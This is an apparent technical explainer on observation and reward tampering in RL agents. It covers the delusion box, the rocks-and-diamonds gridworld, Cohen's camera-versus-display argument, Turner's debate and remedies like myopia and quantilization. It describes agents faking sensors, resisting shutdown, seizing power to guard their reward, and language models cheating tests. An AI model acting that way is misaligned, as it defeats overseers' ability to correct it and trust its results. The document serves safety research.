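The argument depends on P becoming high enough. At first, the agent does not know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored until P is "as high as needed", but a real learner might never get that far. An agent that has never come across the box, and gives it a negligible probability, may keep doing the task for as long as anyone watches it. It would then be behaving well because it did not know about the box, and further exploration could change its behaviour.

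Rewriting the agent's code would not remove the incentive either. Ring and Orseau mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Such a machine would still use the box, because doing so increases its expected utility.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) says that for reinforcement learning agents, the delusion box is precisely analogous to the rat experiments behind the term "wireheading", because in both cases an action directly increases the reward. An agent without a reward signal has nothing exactly equivalent to the rat's electrode, but it may still use the box.

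### An agent with a goal

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is of this kind. Its utility function depends on the observations received so far, not on a reward signal. The function gives 1 when the observations show that the agent has reached its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so a goal that takes n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ.

Let n be the length of the shortest series of observations that would count as reaching the goal, and let m be the number of actions that the agent needs to bring about such a series without the box. The box can show the shortest series straight away, which is worth at least P × 2⁻ⁿ. Reaching the goal in the inner environment is worth at most 2⁻ᵐ. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

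P > 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ

If the goal takes ten actions to reach and three observations to fake, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%. If it takes five actions to reach, the threshold is 25%. If the agent can reach the goal as fast as the box can fake it, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives no reason to use the box. The goal-seeking agent uses the box to save time, rather than to get a higher reward as the reinforcement learning agent does, so its incentive is stronger when the goal is slow and difficult to reach.

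The reinforcement learning agent overwrites only its reward and still receives accurate information about its surroundings, whereas the goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations and so loses that information. Ring and Orseau find that an agent rewarded for predicting its observations would also replace them, while an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

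The agents considered so far cannot die, so they lose nothing by ignoring the inner environment. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Each action now has a third part, in which the agent proposes the code for the next step, but the environment determines what code actually runs. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

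They argue that an optimal reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an optimal survival agent, but only in a special case. The agent already knows how its environment works, and its code can be either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The observation has room for both the false reward and everything the inner environment reports, including the true reward. The original code sets the box to output 1, so the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until the simpleton replaces that code, and 0 at every step afterward. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's utility is 1, so the same policies are optimal for both.

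The conclusion depends on these conditions. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the false reward would continue after the replacement, and the original agent would have no reason to resist it. If the agent could fake its reward only by faking the whole observation, it would have to choose between a high reward and being able to see approaching threats. The goal-seeking agent faces this choice. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal honestly, or use the box at once if the honest route looks dangerous. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that agents that have to learn about their environment would come to behave like the optimal agent, but they do not prove it.

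Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but it can when the agent may stop receiving rewards altogether. If death is worth 0, an agent does better to survive when its rewards in life lie between 0 and 1, and better to die when they lie between −1 and 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant can turn an agent like AIXI from suicidal to "dogmatically self-preserving". The drive to survive in Ring and Orseau's example therefore depends partly on their choice of rewards between 0 and 1, with 0 for the agent that has lost its code.

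Later writers have kept the conclusion but dropped most of the formal argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a simple agent may only associate high rewards with the behaviour its trainers want, while one with a good model of the world can work out that controlling the reward is enough. The paper compares this to a trained grizzly bear realising it can take the fish used to reward it. People might switch the agent off or undo the tampering, so the optimal policy includes stopping them. The paper concludes that even the possibility of future tampering would give the agent a reason to preserve itself and to deceive.

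*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal version, in a POMDP with one action that switches the agent off and another, called REWIRE, that fixes every future reward at a set amount. Being off is worth 0, so the agent resists shutdown whenever it expects more than 0 from continuing. The proof assumes that the amount fixed by REWIRE is more than twice any reward the agent could earn legitimately. It shows that an optimal agent tampers in some environments, but not how common those environments are, since the assumption makes tampering far more rewarding than the task from the outset. In the two-drawer example, by contrast, the picture earns no more than a real diamond would, and it is attractive because the agent is uncertain about finding the diamond.

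### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues use the name "rocks and diamonds" for the gridworld behind the taped-up picture. In its basic version, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid by walking into them. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

In the version with observation tampering, the agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of itself. The reward function uses the same view and counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two squares of the grid alter the view. Each step onto one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible squares, and each step onto the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same place in the agent's view as it moves. If there are already four fakes, stepping on either square removes them all.

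The designer wants the agent to push the real diamond into the goal area, which takes a step up and a step to the right. The agent gets the highest observed reward by stepping on the fake-diamond square until all four visible squares show diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without needing to move the real diamond.

Everitt and colleagues represent the relation between the world and the observation with a variable of its own, Θ. The state S and the value of Θ together determine the observation O, which determines the reward R. Two chains then run from the agent's first action A₁ to its next reward:

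A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The agent follows the first chain when it pushes the diamond and the second when it adds a fake. The second chain is the basis for Everitt and colleagues' Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with the observations that determine its reward. They define an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that increases its observed reward.

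The two-drawer example shows why the word "may" is needed. The same two chains, one through the tray and one through the tape, exist at every value of p, but the agent tampers at p = 0.3 and not at p = 0.05.

Majha and colleagues tried similar cases with an agent that approximates AIXI. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action by simulating many possible futures. The agent searches a grid, between 7 × 7 and 20 × 20 squares in size, for a dispenser that gives a high reward with a fixed probability. It knows the layout of the grid but not where the dispenser is. It loses a little reward for each move and more for walking into a wall.

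One blue square tampers with the agent's observations. In one version, stepping on it replaces everything the agent sees from then on with a view of gold on all sides, the observation with the highest reward. In another, it changes the rule that produces observations so that every location looks like gold. The agent went to the blue square in both versions, as the diagrams had suggested it might. Agents with limited computing power did not always find this strategy, but they used it consistently when Majha and colleagues let them plan far enough ahead. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead may miss the benefit of the blue square, because it comes later than the penalties for moving there.

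### Shared and separate sensors

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent and the reward function share an observation. A fake diamond therefore blocks part of the agent's own view, which may lower its later reward. Everitt and colleagues say this somewhat reduces the incentive to tamper. In the diagram, the observation also affects the agent's next action and, through it, a later reward. An accurate observation is more useful than a false one for earning that later reward.

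The two-drawer example shows how large this deterrent can be. Let p be 0.5, and suppose the agent then faces a second task, worth v if it can see through the camera and v/2 if it cannot. Suppose the picture does not affect how the second task is scored, perhaps because the reward comes from a weighing scale. If the agent leaves the lens clear, it scans, opens a drawer and then does the second task, for a total of 0.8 + v. If it covers the lens, it gets 0.9 + v/2. Covering the lens gains 0.1 on the first task and loses v/2 on the second, so the agent leaves the lens clear when v is greater than 0.2.

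| v | Clear lens | Covered lens, shared camera | Covered lens, separate cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | **1.0** |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | **1.3** |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | **1.9** |

The loss of v/2 is the value of information described in the previous section, and here it counts against tampering. A smaller loss is enough to deter an agent that is surer of the first task. At p = 0.15, opening the likelier drawer already earns 0.85, so covering the lens gains only 0.05. This is less than v/2 when v is greater than 0.1, so the agent then leaves the lens uncovered.

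The last column of the table shows the case where the agent sees through one camera and its reward depends on another. Covering the reward camera no longer affects the agent's sight, so an agent that covers it gets 0.9 + v, which is 0.1 more than it gets with both lenses clear, however valuable the later task is. Everitt and colleagues accordingly expect a stronger net incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function use different observations. Many practical systems have this arrangement, such as a robot with its own cameras whose reward depends on a wall sensor or on scores given by a person. A designer may install a separate sensor to keep it out of the agent's reach, but if the agent can reach it after all, the separation makes tampering more attractive.

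Sharing a sensor also doesn't prevent tampering if the agent can tamper selectively. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent receives its reward and its other information in the same observation, but it can rewrite the reward and leave the information alone, so it loses no information by tampering. In the two-drawer example, the agent could cover the camera with a removable picture. If peeling the picture off carried a penalty below 0.1, an agent that expected a valuable second task would cover the camera, collect the reward for the first task and then peel the picture off. The gridworld agent can similarly clear its lens by adding a fifth fake.

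The result also depends on the assumption about the weighing scale. If the same picture also earned the full reward for the second task, a blinded agent would receive v instead of v/2, so the agent would lose this reason not to blind itself. An agent avoids blinding itself only if some of its later reward depends on facts that it needs to see and cannot fake.

### "Observation-utility maximizers"

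Papers use "observation-utility maximization", a term Daniel Dewey introduced in 2011, in different senses, so it can be hard to tell which of these agents a paper is about. Everitt and colleagues use it for the optimisation of a reward that depends on the whole history of observations and actions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use it for a way of evaluating plans. They imagine a box that issues rewards. An agent that tries to get a high output from the box has a reason to hack it. An observation-utility maximizer, in their sense, predicts the outcome of each plan and uses the current box to score that outcome. A plan to hack the box generally would not score well. Demski and Garrabrant write that with this change "the problem vanishes", and note that other authors would still count such an agent as a reinforcement learner.

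Evaluating plans with the agent's present reward rule removes the problem of reward function tampering, but whether it also removes observation tampering depends on the rule's input. Suppose the two-drawer agent's rule gives 1 if the camera shows a diamond. The agent predicts that the camera will show a diamond after it tapes the picture over the lens, so the present rule gives the plan a 1. The agent then covers the lens, even though its rule is intact. It would reject the plan if it applied a rule about the tray's contents to its prediction of those contents, but the reward would then no longer be sensor-based. Hibbard's remedy goes in this direction by defining a utility function on the agent's learned model of the world.

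A reward that depends on the whole history can also discourage observation tampering, as long as the history includes actions. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function that depends on every past observation, yet it uses the box, because false observations look the same as true ones without a record of the agent's actions. In the two-drawer example, a rule that gave 1 only if the camera showed a diamond and the agent had never used the tape would reduce the value of covering the lens from 0.9 to −0.1, but the designer would have to know about the tape to write that rule.

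Everitt and colleagues show that a designer does not, in principle, need such knowledge. If some fixed plan reliably accomplishes the task, the designer can write a reward function that gives reward only while the history matches that plan. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that moved one step up, then one step right, and then stopped. They concede that this has little practical use, since programming the agent with the plan directly would usually be easier.

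## Uncertainty about what the reward signal measures

The two-drawer agent knew whether its reward depended on the tray or on the camera. An agent that learns about the world from experience has to work this out, and its experience may fit more than one answer. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that such an agent has a reason to find out by tampering.

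### The display and the camera

Their example is a magic box whose display shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people care about. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will raise the number by improving the world.

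In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that nobody knows how to turn an instruction like "improve the world" into a program that selects actions to carry it out. Information about the goal therefore has to reach the agent through some physical process, such as a camera recording. A chess program can plan with rules its designers wrote down, but nobody can write down the rules of the real world, so the agent has to learn how its actions lead to rewards.

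If nothing has come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The *display hypothesis* is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *camera hypothesis* is that it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the display is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. Because both have made the same predictions, the agent's experience has not changed their relative probabilities. Other hypotheses also fit, such as that the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the digit-reading program.

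The agent can test the two main hypotheses against each other by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, it will then receive a reward equal to the number on the paper, which refutes the display hypothesis. This is the only possible result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

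Designers might try to correct the agent by pressing a button to mark such a reward as false. The agent's record would then fit a slightly longer hypothesis, that the reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too complex for an agent to consider, but he leaves open whether the approach is practical.

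### Six assumptions

Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. Otherwise, it might never think of the camera hypothesis. Cohen gives the example of an agent talking with a depressed patient. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing the cause of the depression.

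The second assumption is that the agent understands what it gains and loses by learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. Such an agent runs an experiment whenever it expects to gain more than it loses, as the two-drawer agent does when it scans at p = 0.5 but not at p = 0.05.

The third is that the agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen expects this to fail for a program that only plays chess, because "the world is a chessboard and winning earns reward" is much simpler than a description of the Earth that includes a computer, a simulated board and a memory cell that records who won. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already needs to model things like computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little to its model.

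The fourth assumption is that the agent can run the experiment without losing much reward. Cohen argues that anyone who denies this is claiming that no such experiment exists, which is hard to show when the agent is better than people at finding one.

Under these four assumptions, the agent runs the experiment and accepts the camera hypothesis. The fifth assumption is that an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, which here includes gaining enough power to control permanently what the camera sees. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win, so people could not stop it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would use all available energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, leaving people with too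 little to survive.

The fifth and sixth assumptions also affect whether the agent tampers at all. Cohen says in the interview that people would switch off a less capable agent if it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way for it to earn long-term reward. The argument therefore does not imply that an agent of roughly human ability will tamper openly.

The likelihood that all the assumptions hold at once is a matter of judgement. In his essay, Cohen gives a 10% chance that every very advanced agent built by developers who are not trying to avoid the problem would break at least one assumption. He intends this as an optimistic figure.

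### When the experiment is worth its cost

The second, third and fourth assumptions fit into a short calculation. Let w be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, and let N be the number of steps it has left. Honest work earns h per step on either hypothesis. To test the hypotheses, the agent stops work for one step and holds a picture of a 1 in front of the camera. For simplicity, suppose this earns 1 if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if the display hypothesis is true. The agent then follows whichever policy the result favours. Its expected total rewards are:

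Work honestly throughout: Nh

Test first: wN + (1 − w)(N − 1)h

Testing is better when

w > h / (h + N(1 − h))

| Steps left (N) | Threshold for w, h = 0.5 | Threshold for w, h = 0.8 | Threshold for w, h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

If an agent has enough steps left, even an unlikely hypothesis is worth testing. Suppose the agent expects a reward of h = 0.8 per step without the test, has N = 100 steps left, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of w = 0.04. On the step when it runs the test, it expects 0.04 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.76. If the camera hypothesis is true, it gains 0.2 on each of the 99 later steps, so the expected gain is 0.04 × 99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79, slightly more than the loss. An agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ has the same threshold as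 one with 1/(1 − γ) steps left, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps.

An agent that had to commit at the start to one policy for all N steps would tamper only if w was greater than h, regardless of N. At h = 0.8 and N = 100, the fall in the threshold from 0.8 to 0.04 therefore comes entirely from the value of information. The value of information gave the agent a reason to keep its sensors accurate under a state-based reward, but here it gives the agent a reason to block a sensor, because testing what the reward signal measures requires tampering with observations.

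The two-drawer agent would face the same choice if it did not know whether its reward was state-based or sensor-based. Suppose p is 0.5 and someone hides a new diamond each round. Taping up the picture and then opening a drawer is an unreliable test, because a lucky choice of drawer earns the full reward on either hypothesis. Taping up the picture and leaving the tray empty is a reliable test. It earns 0.9 if the reward is sensor-based and −0.1 if it is state-based, compared with 0.8 for scanning. With one round left, the agent should run this test only if it gives the sensor-based hypothesis a probability above 0.9. With 100 rounds left, a probability of about 0.043 is enough, because the picture stays up and earns 1 in every later round if the reward is sensor-based.

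A test may not be worthwhile even if the agent has a long future, because people may notice it and switch the agent off, so that it earns nothing afterwards. In the display example, with h = 0.8, N = 100 and w = 0.5, the agent should run the test only if the chance of being switched off is below about 11%. Giving it a million steps instead of 100 barely changes that figure, because an agent with more future reward to gain from tampering also has more to lose from being switched off. Cohen's fourth assumption therefore has to cover the risk of discovery as well as the step of work lost to the test.

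### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The calculation applies to an agent that plans its actions to maximise reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

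On Turner's account, reward is a signal that the training process uses to change the agent. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those times concern trash and cans, so the training strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button changes it, but this gives it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of putting trash away.

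A note that Turner added in 2023 restricts the post to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ after an action a in state s by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return that followed the action, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, and α sets the size of the change. The return affects the policy only through this update, and the policy does not need to receive it as an input. The update can reinforce only actions that the agent has tried.

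Suppose a policy has probability ε of tampering, which earns a reward of 1, and otherwise works honestly, which earns h. If θ is the log-odds of tampering, the average update to θ is proportional to ε(1 − ε)(1 − h). At h = 0.8, this is 0.05 when ε is one half but only 0.0002 when ε is one in a thousand. An agent that hardly ever tries a form of tampering will therefore be very slow to learn it through training. Cohen's agent, by contrast, can work out that an experiment is worthwhile without having tried it.

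Turner and Cohen agree about agents designed to maximise reward, but disagree about how much trained agents resemble optimal ones. Turner accepts that AIXI would tamper, but does not regard it as the limit of any real training process. He also points out that the theorems showing that a learning algorithm converges on the optimal policy assume that it explores enough, and no sensible agent in the real world would try every action at least once.

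Training selects for agents that get high reward, which is one argument that they will prefer to manipulate the observations that determine that reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

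In his essay, Cohen reads Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope as disputing the first assumption, since an agent that is not trying to get reward will not form hypotheses about where reward comes from. He asks them to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, test ideas about what raises the score, and act on the best one. Cohen argues that this is deliberate reward optimisation, whatever one calls it, and that an agent that has learned to do it in games would find it effective elsewhere.

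Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution. In the interview, he says that evolution is a slow optimiser and has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. He adds that evolution learns only from what happens, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can learn from simulated situations that have never occurred. In the essay, he argues that many human desires are innate, so people's lack of interest in maximising their own reward signal is weak evidence about agents whose goals come only from reinforcement.

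Part of the disagreement is about words. Cohen says that a program that "just wants to win at chess" is the same as one convinced that its reward comes from winning. In his terms, Turner's robot gives the display hypothesis a probability close to 1, and the dispute is over the third assumption, about bias. The video games show that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks needs to learn from its reward, but they don't show that a robot trained only to handle trash will come to care about the button.

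Even if Turner is right about reward, an agent may still have an incentive to tamper with other observations. Cohen describes a chatbot that has learned to seek replies such as "perfect, that's great". Its goal is an observation other than the reward signal, so the chatbot could achieve it by interfering with what its microphone picks up. Turner's argument rules out an incentive to tamper only if the agent's learned goal concerns the world itself, such as trash being in a can, rather than an observation of the world.

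Commenters on Turner's post dispute his claim that training gives reward optimisers no advantage. One argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour the first approach over time. This can happen only if the two approaches sometimes lead to different actions during training. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern takes reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. Turner does accept that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for rewarding actions.

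*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) suggests instead that the people who design the algorithms might select for agents that pursue reward. For example, the developers of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world and plans with it, worked hard to find a method that earns a lot of reward. A commenter there doubts that this selection pressure is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward.

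Language models have since weakened one of Turner's arguments. In 2022, he reasoned that an agent would learn to care about things like trash before it had any concept of reward, so the concept would form too late for reward to become its main goal. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. By late 2025, Turner had withdrawn this argument and considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

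Models often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Turner does not count this as reward optimisation, because the model still produces something that passes the test rather than interfering with the reward signal for its own sake. He gives more weight to the finding that language models rarely rewrite their own reward functions, even after training on easier exploits. In a review of Turner's post, Olli Järviniemi agrees that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, but he counts the cheating on software tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, as real reward-seeking.

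A model that hard-codes the expected answers may be pursuing reward, trying to make the tests pass, or repeating a habit that training reinforced, and its behaviour alone cannot show which. Even a model that mentions reward in its written reasoning may just mean "doing well". To tell whether a model is pursuing reward or passed tests, an experiment would have to make it choose between them, much as the paper in front of the camera makes the two numbers differ. De Font Reaulx (2026), in slides on natural agents, describes a similar puzzle about people and animals. Whatever plays the role of reward in them has to be simple enough to be an innate learning signal, yet it is also supposed to be what they ultimately try to achieve.

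### Which assumption each remedy breaks

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem: myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. A *myopic* agent cares only about its next reward or next few rewards. This breaks the fourth assumption, because one step of lost work is a large part of a short future. In the calculation above, an agent with h = 0.8 and one step left tests the camera hypothesis only if w is above 0.8. The agent can still learn from all its past experience, because myopia limits only how far ahead it looks.

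Cohen warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might still gain by breaking the clock that ends the hour. His own design therefore seals the agent in a room with the operator who gives the rewards and ends the episode before the operator leaves, so any effect the agent had on the outside world would come too late to change its reward. If the room really is sealed, the design also violates the fifth assumption. People outside benefit only from what the operator has learned and can explain.

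*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tests a related method in a gridworld with a camera. The agent gets an observed reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the ideal reward is 1 for the first box and -1 for each extra box. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. With two boxes, an agent that pushes one in gets 1 on both measures. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both in gets an observed reward of 2 and an ideal reward of 0.

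Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent that considers only immediate reward has no reason to do it. Approval for actions that will turn out well later makes up for the agent's lack of foresight. In the gridworld, *MONA* simulates this approval with a policy that is already optimal for the ideal reward. Designers of real systems do not have such a policy. Cohen had argued that an agent trained on people's estimates of the long-term value of its actions would do what a person considered most promising. Such an agent would be about as capable and as safe as an imitation of a careful person.

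*Imitation learning* trains a system to do what a person would do in the same situation. The argument does not apply to such a system, because it does not try to maximise anything whose source it could investigate. Cohen would most like developers to adopt this remedy, but he expects many to want systems that do better than people.

*Quantilization*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, is a compromise between imitation and optimisation. The system imitates a person but chooses only from the best fraction q of the actions that person might take, ranked by expected reward. If the person would take an action with probability b, the system takes it with probability at most b/q. For example, if the person would cover the camera with probability one in a million, then at q = 0.1 the system covers it with probability at most one in 100,000. At q = one in a trillion, b/q is far above 1, so the limit rules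 nothing out.

A quantilizer breaks the second assumption because it does not freely choose the experiment with the greatest expected benefit. Cohen worries mainly that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation must assign a small probability to many strange actions because it cannot rule them out. A strong quantilizer would then choose among those actions almost as freely as an ordinary optimiser. He suggests an imitator that asks for another demonstration when it is unsure. He notes that developers who fine-tune language models often penalise them for moving too far from the original text-predicting model, which has an effect similar to quantilization. He expects the penalty to shrink as reinforcement learning improves, because developers set it to get the best performance.

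*Risk aversion* also breaks the second assumption. Cohen's pessimistic agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model on which it does worst. If the set includes both the display and the camera hypotheses, honest work is worth Nh in the worst case and testing only (N − 1)h. The agent therefore never runs the test, however large N is, as long as the display hypothesis stays in the set. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it, so it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. If it is too pessimistic, it may never do much better than the mentor, and if it is not pessimistic enough, it may discard the display hypothesis and tamper.

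*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from what people do, but it has the same ambiguity. Cohen points out that the agent has to receive a record of people's actions. It might conclude that people act to achieve good results, or that they act to make human-like actions appear in the record. If it believed the second hypothesis, its best strategy would be to take over the machine that holds the record. Cohen thinks an agent might be somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start, which would make the third assumption fail, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

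Cohen's essay adds a remedy he had overlooked in the paper, which is to stop showing the agent its reward. The agent still tries to maximise the reward it would have received, but it can no longer find out by experiment whether that reward depends on the display or the camera. It therefore maximises the average of the two possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. A powerful agent might do both by putting a 1 in front of the camera and also improving the world. If it could do only one, it would tamper when w was greater than h, the same threshold as for an agent that has to commit at the start. The agent also can't learn more about its goal from later rewards.

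## Rewards computed from the agent's own beliefs

An agent that never sees its reward cannot run experiments on it, but the reward may still depend on what a camera shows. Hibbard proposed using a *model-based utility function* instead. The agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, and its reward depends on what the model implies about the world. An observation then affects the reward only through what the agent learns from it.

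An earlier version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues compares this procedure with ordinary sensor-based planning. Both agents infer the current state from their past actions and observations, then simulate what would follow from each policy. The sensor-based agent adds up R(O), the reward for each simulated observation, while the model-based agent adds up R(S), the reward for each simulated state. If both simulate covering the camera with a picture of a diamond, only the sensor-based agent counts the picture towards its reward, because the model-based agent evaluates what is really on the tray.

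In the two-drawer example, the belief-based reward is the agent's probability that a diamond is on the tray. After the agent opens the right-hand drawer at p = 0.3, this probability averages 0.7 whether or not the picture covers the lens. The agent learns nothing from a covered camera and still loses 0.1 in reward.

| p | Best option with a clear lens | Cover the camera, sensor-based reward | Cover the camera, belief-based reward |
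|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The last column is the same as under the state-based reward. The belief-based reward is an average of the state-based rewards, weighted by the agent's belief, so the two have the same expected value when the belief is correct. Covering the camera only makes the reward more predictable. At p = 0.3 the agent gets 0.6 every time, instead of 0.9 or −0.1.

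The method needs an accurate model, as Hibbard acknowledges. Suppose the agent has learned from experience that the camera always reports a diamond after the agent tapes up the picture. This experience fits two models, one in which the tape hides the tray and another in which the tape somehow puts a diamond there. If the agent gives the second model a probability m, covering the camera at p = 0.3 earns 0.7 + 0.3m − 0.1, which is more than the 0.8 for scanning when m is above two thirds. This agent has a fixed reward, but it can be unsure what its actions do in the same way that the agent in the magic-box example was unsure what its reward measured.

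Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a good reply if the agent's whole model is poor, but an agent could be wrong about one camera and competent at everything else.

### When the agent would pay not to look

The belief-based reward in the table rises linearly with the agent's belief. A designer might prefer a simpler rule that gives a reward of 1 if the agent is at least 80% sure of its drawer when opening it, and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.85, the agent is already sure enough, so it opens the left-hand drawer and receives 1.

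Suppose someone offers the agent a free scan. The scan will indicate left with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, which would raise the agent's belief in "left" to about 0.98. It will indicate right with probability 0.22, and the agent will then think "right" only about 61% likely, so it will earn nothing whichever drawer it opens. The scan would raise the agent's real chance of finding the diamond from 0.85 to 0.9 but lower its expected reward from 1 to 0.78. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.22 in reward to avoid the scan, or to jam the scanner if the scan ran automatically.

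| p | Reward without a scan | Reward with a free scan | Real success without a scan | Real success with a free scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An agent whose confidence is below the 80% threshold prefers the scan, because nothing else can raise its confidence enough. An agent above the threshold can only lose reward from the scan, unless it is so confident that even an unfavourable result would leave it above 80%, as at p = 0.98.

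Good's theorem does not protect the agent here, because an agent that dislikes what it has learned cannot get the reward for not knowing it. What matters is the shape of the reward f(b) as a function of the belief b. A signal can spread the belief out but cannot shift its average. If f is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, this raises the average reward or leaves it unchanged:

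Σₑ P(e) f(bₑ) ≥ f(b)

Here bₑ is the belief after the result e. If f is concave, with a graph like an upside-down bowl, the inequality reverses. If the graph is a straight line, the two sides are equal. A threshold function is neither convex nor concave, so the effect depends on the starting belief.

These shapes also matter in the camera example. In the following table, the agent again opens the right-hand drawer at p = 0.3, tape is free, and the reward depends on the agent's belief b that a diamond is on the tray.

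| Reward for belief b | Average with a clear lens | With a covered lens |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| b² (convex) | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| √b (concave) | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 1 if b is at least 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 if b is at least 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

A clear lens gives an expected reward of 0.7 under all five rules, because it always leaves the agent certain of success or failure, and every rule gives 1 for certain success and 0 for certain failure. The rules differ in how they reward an agent that remains unsure.

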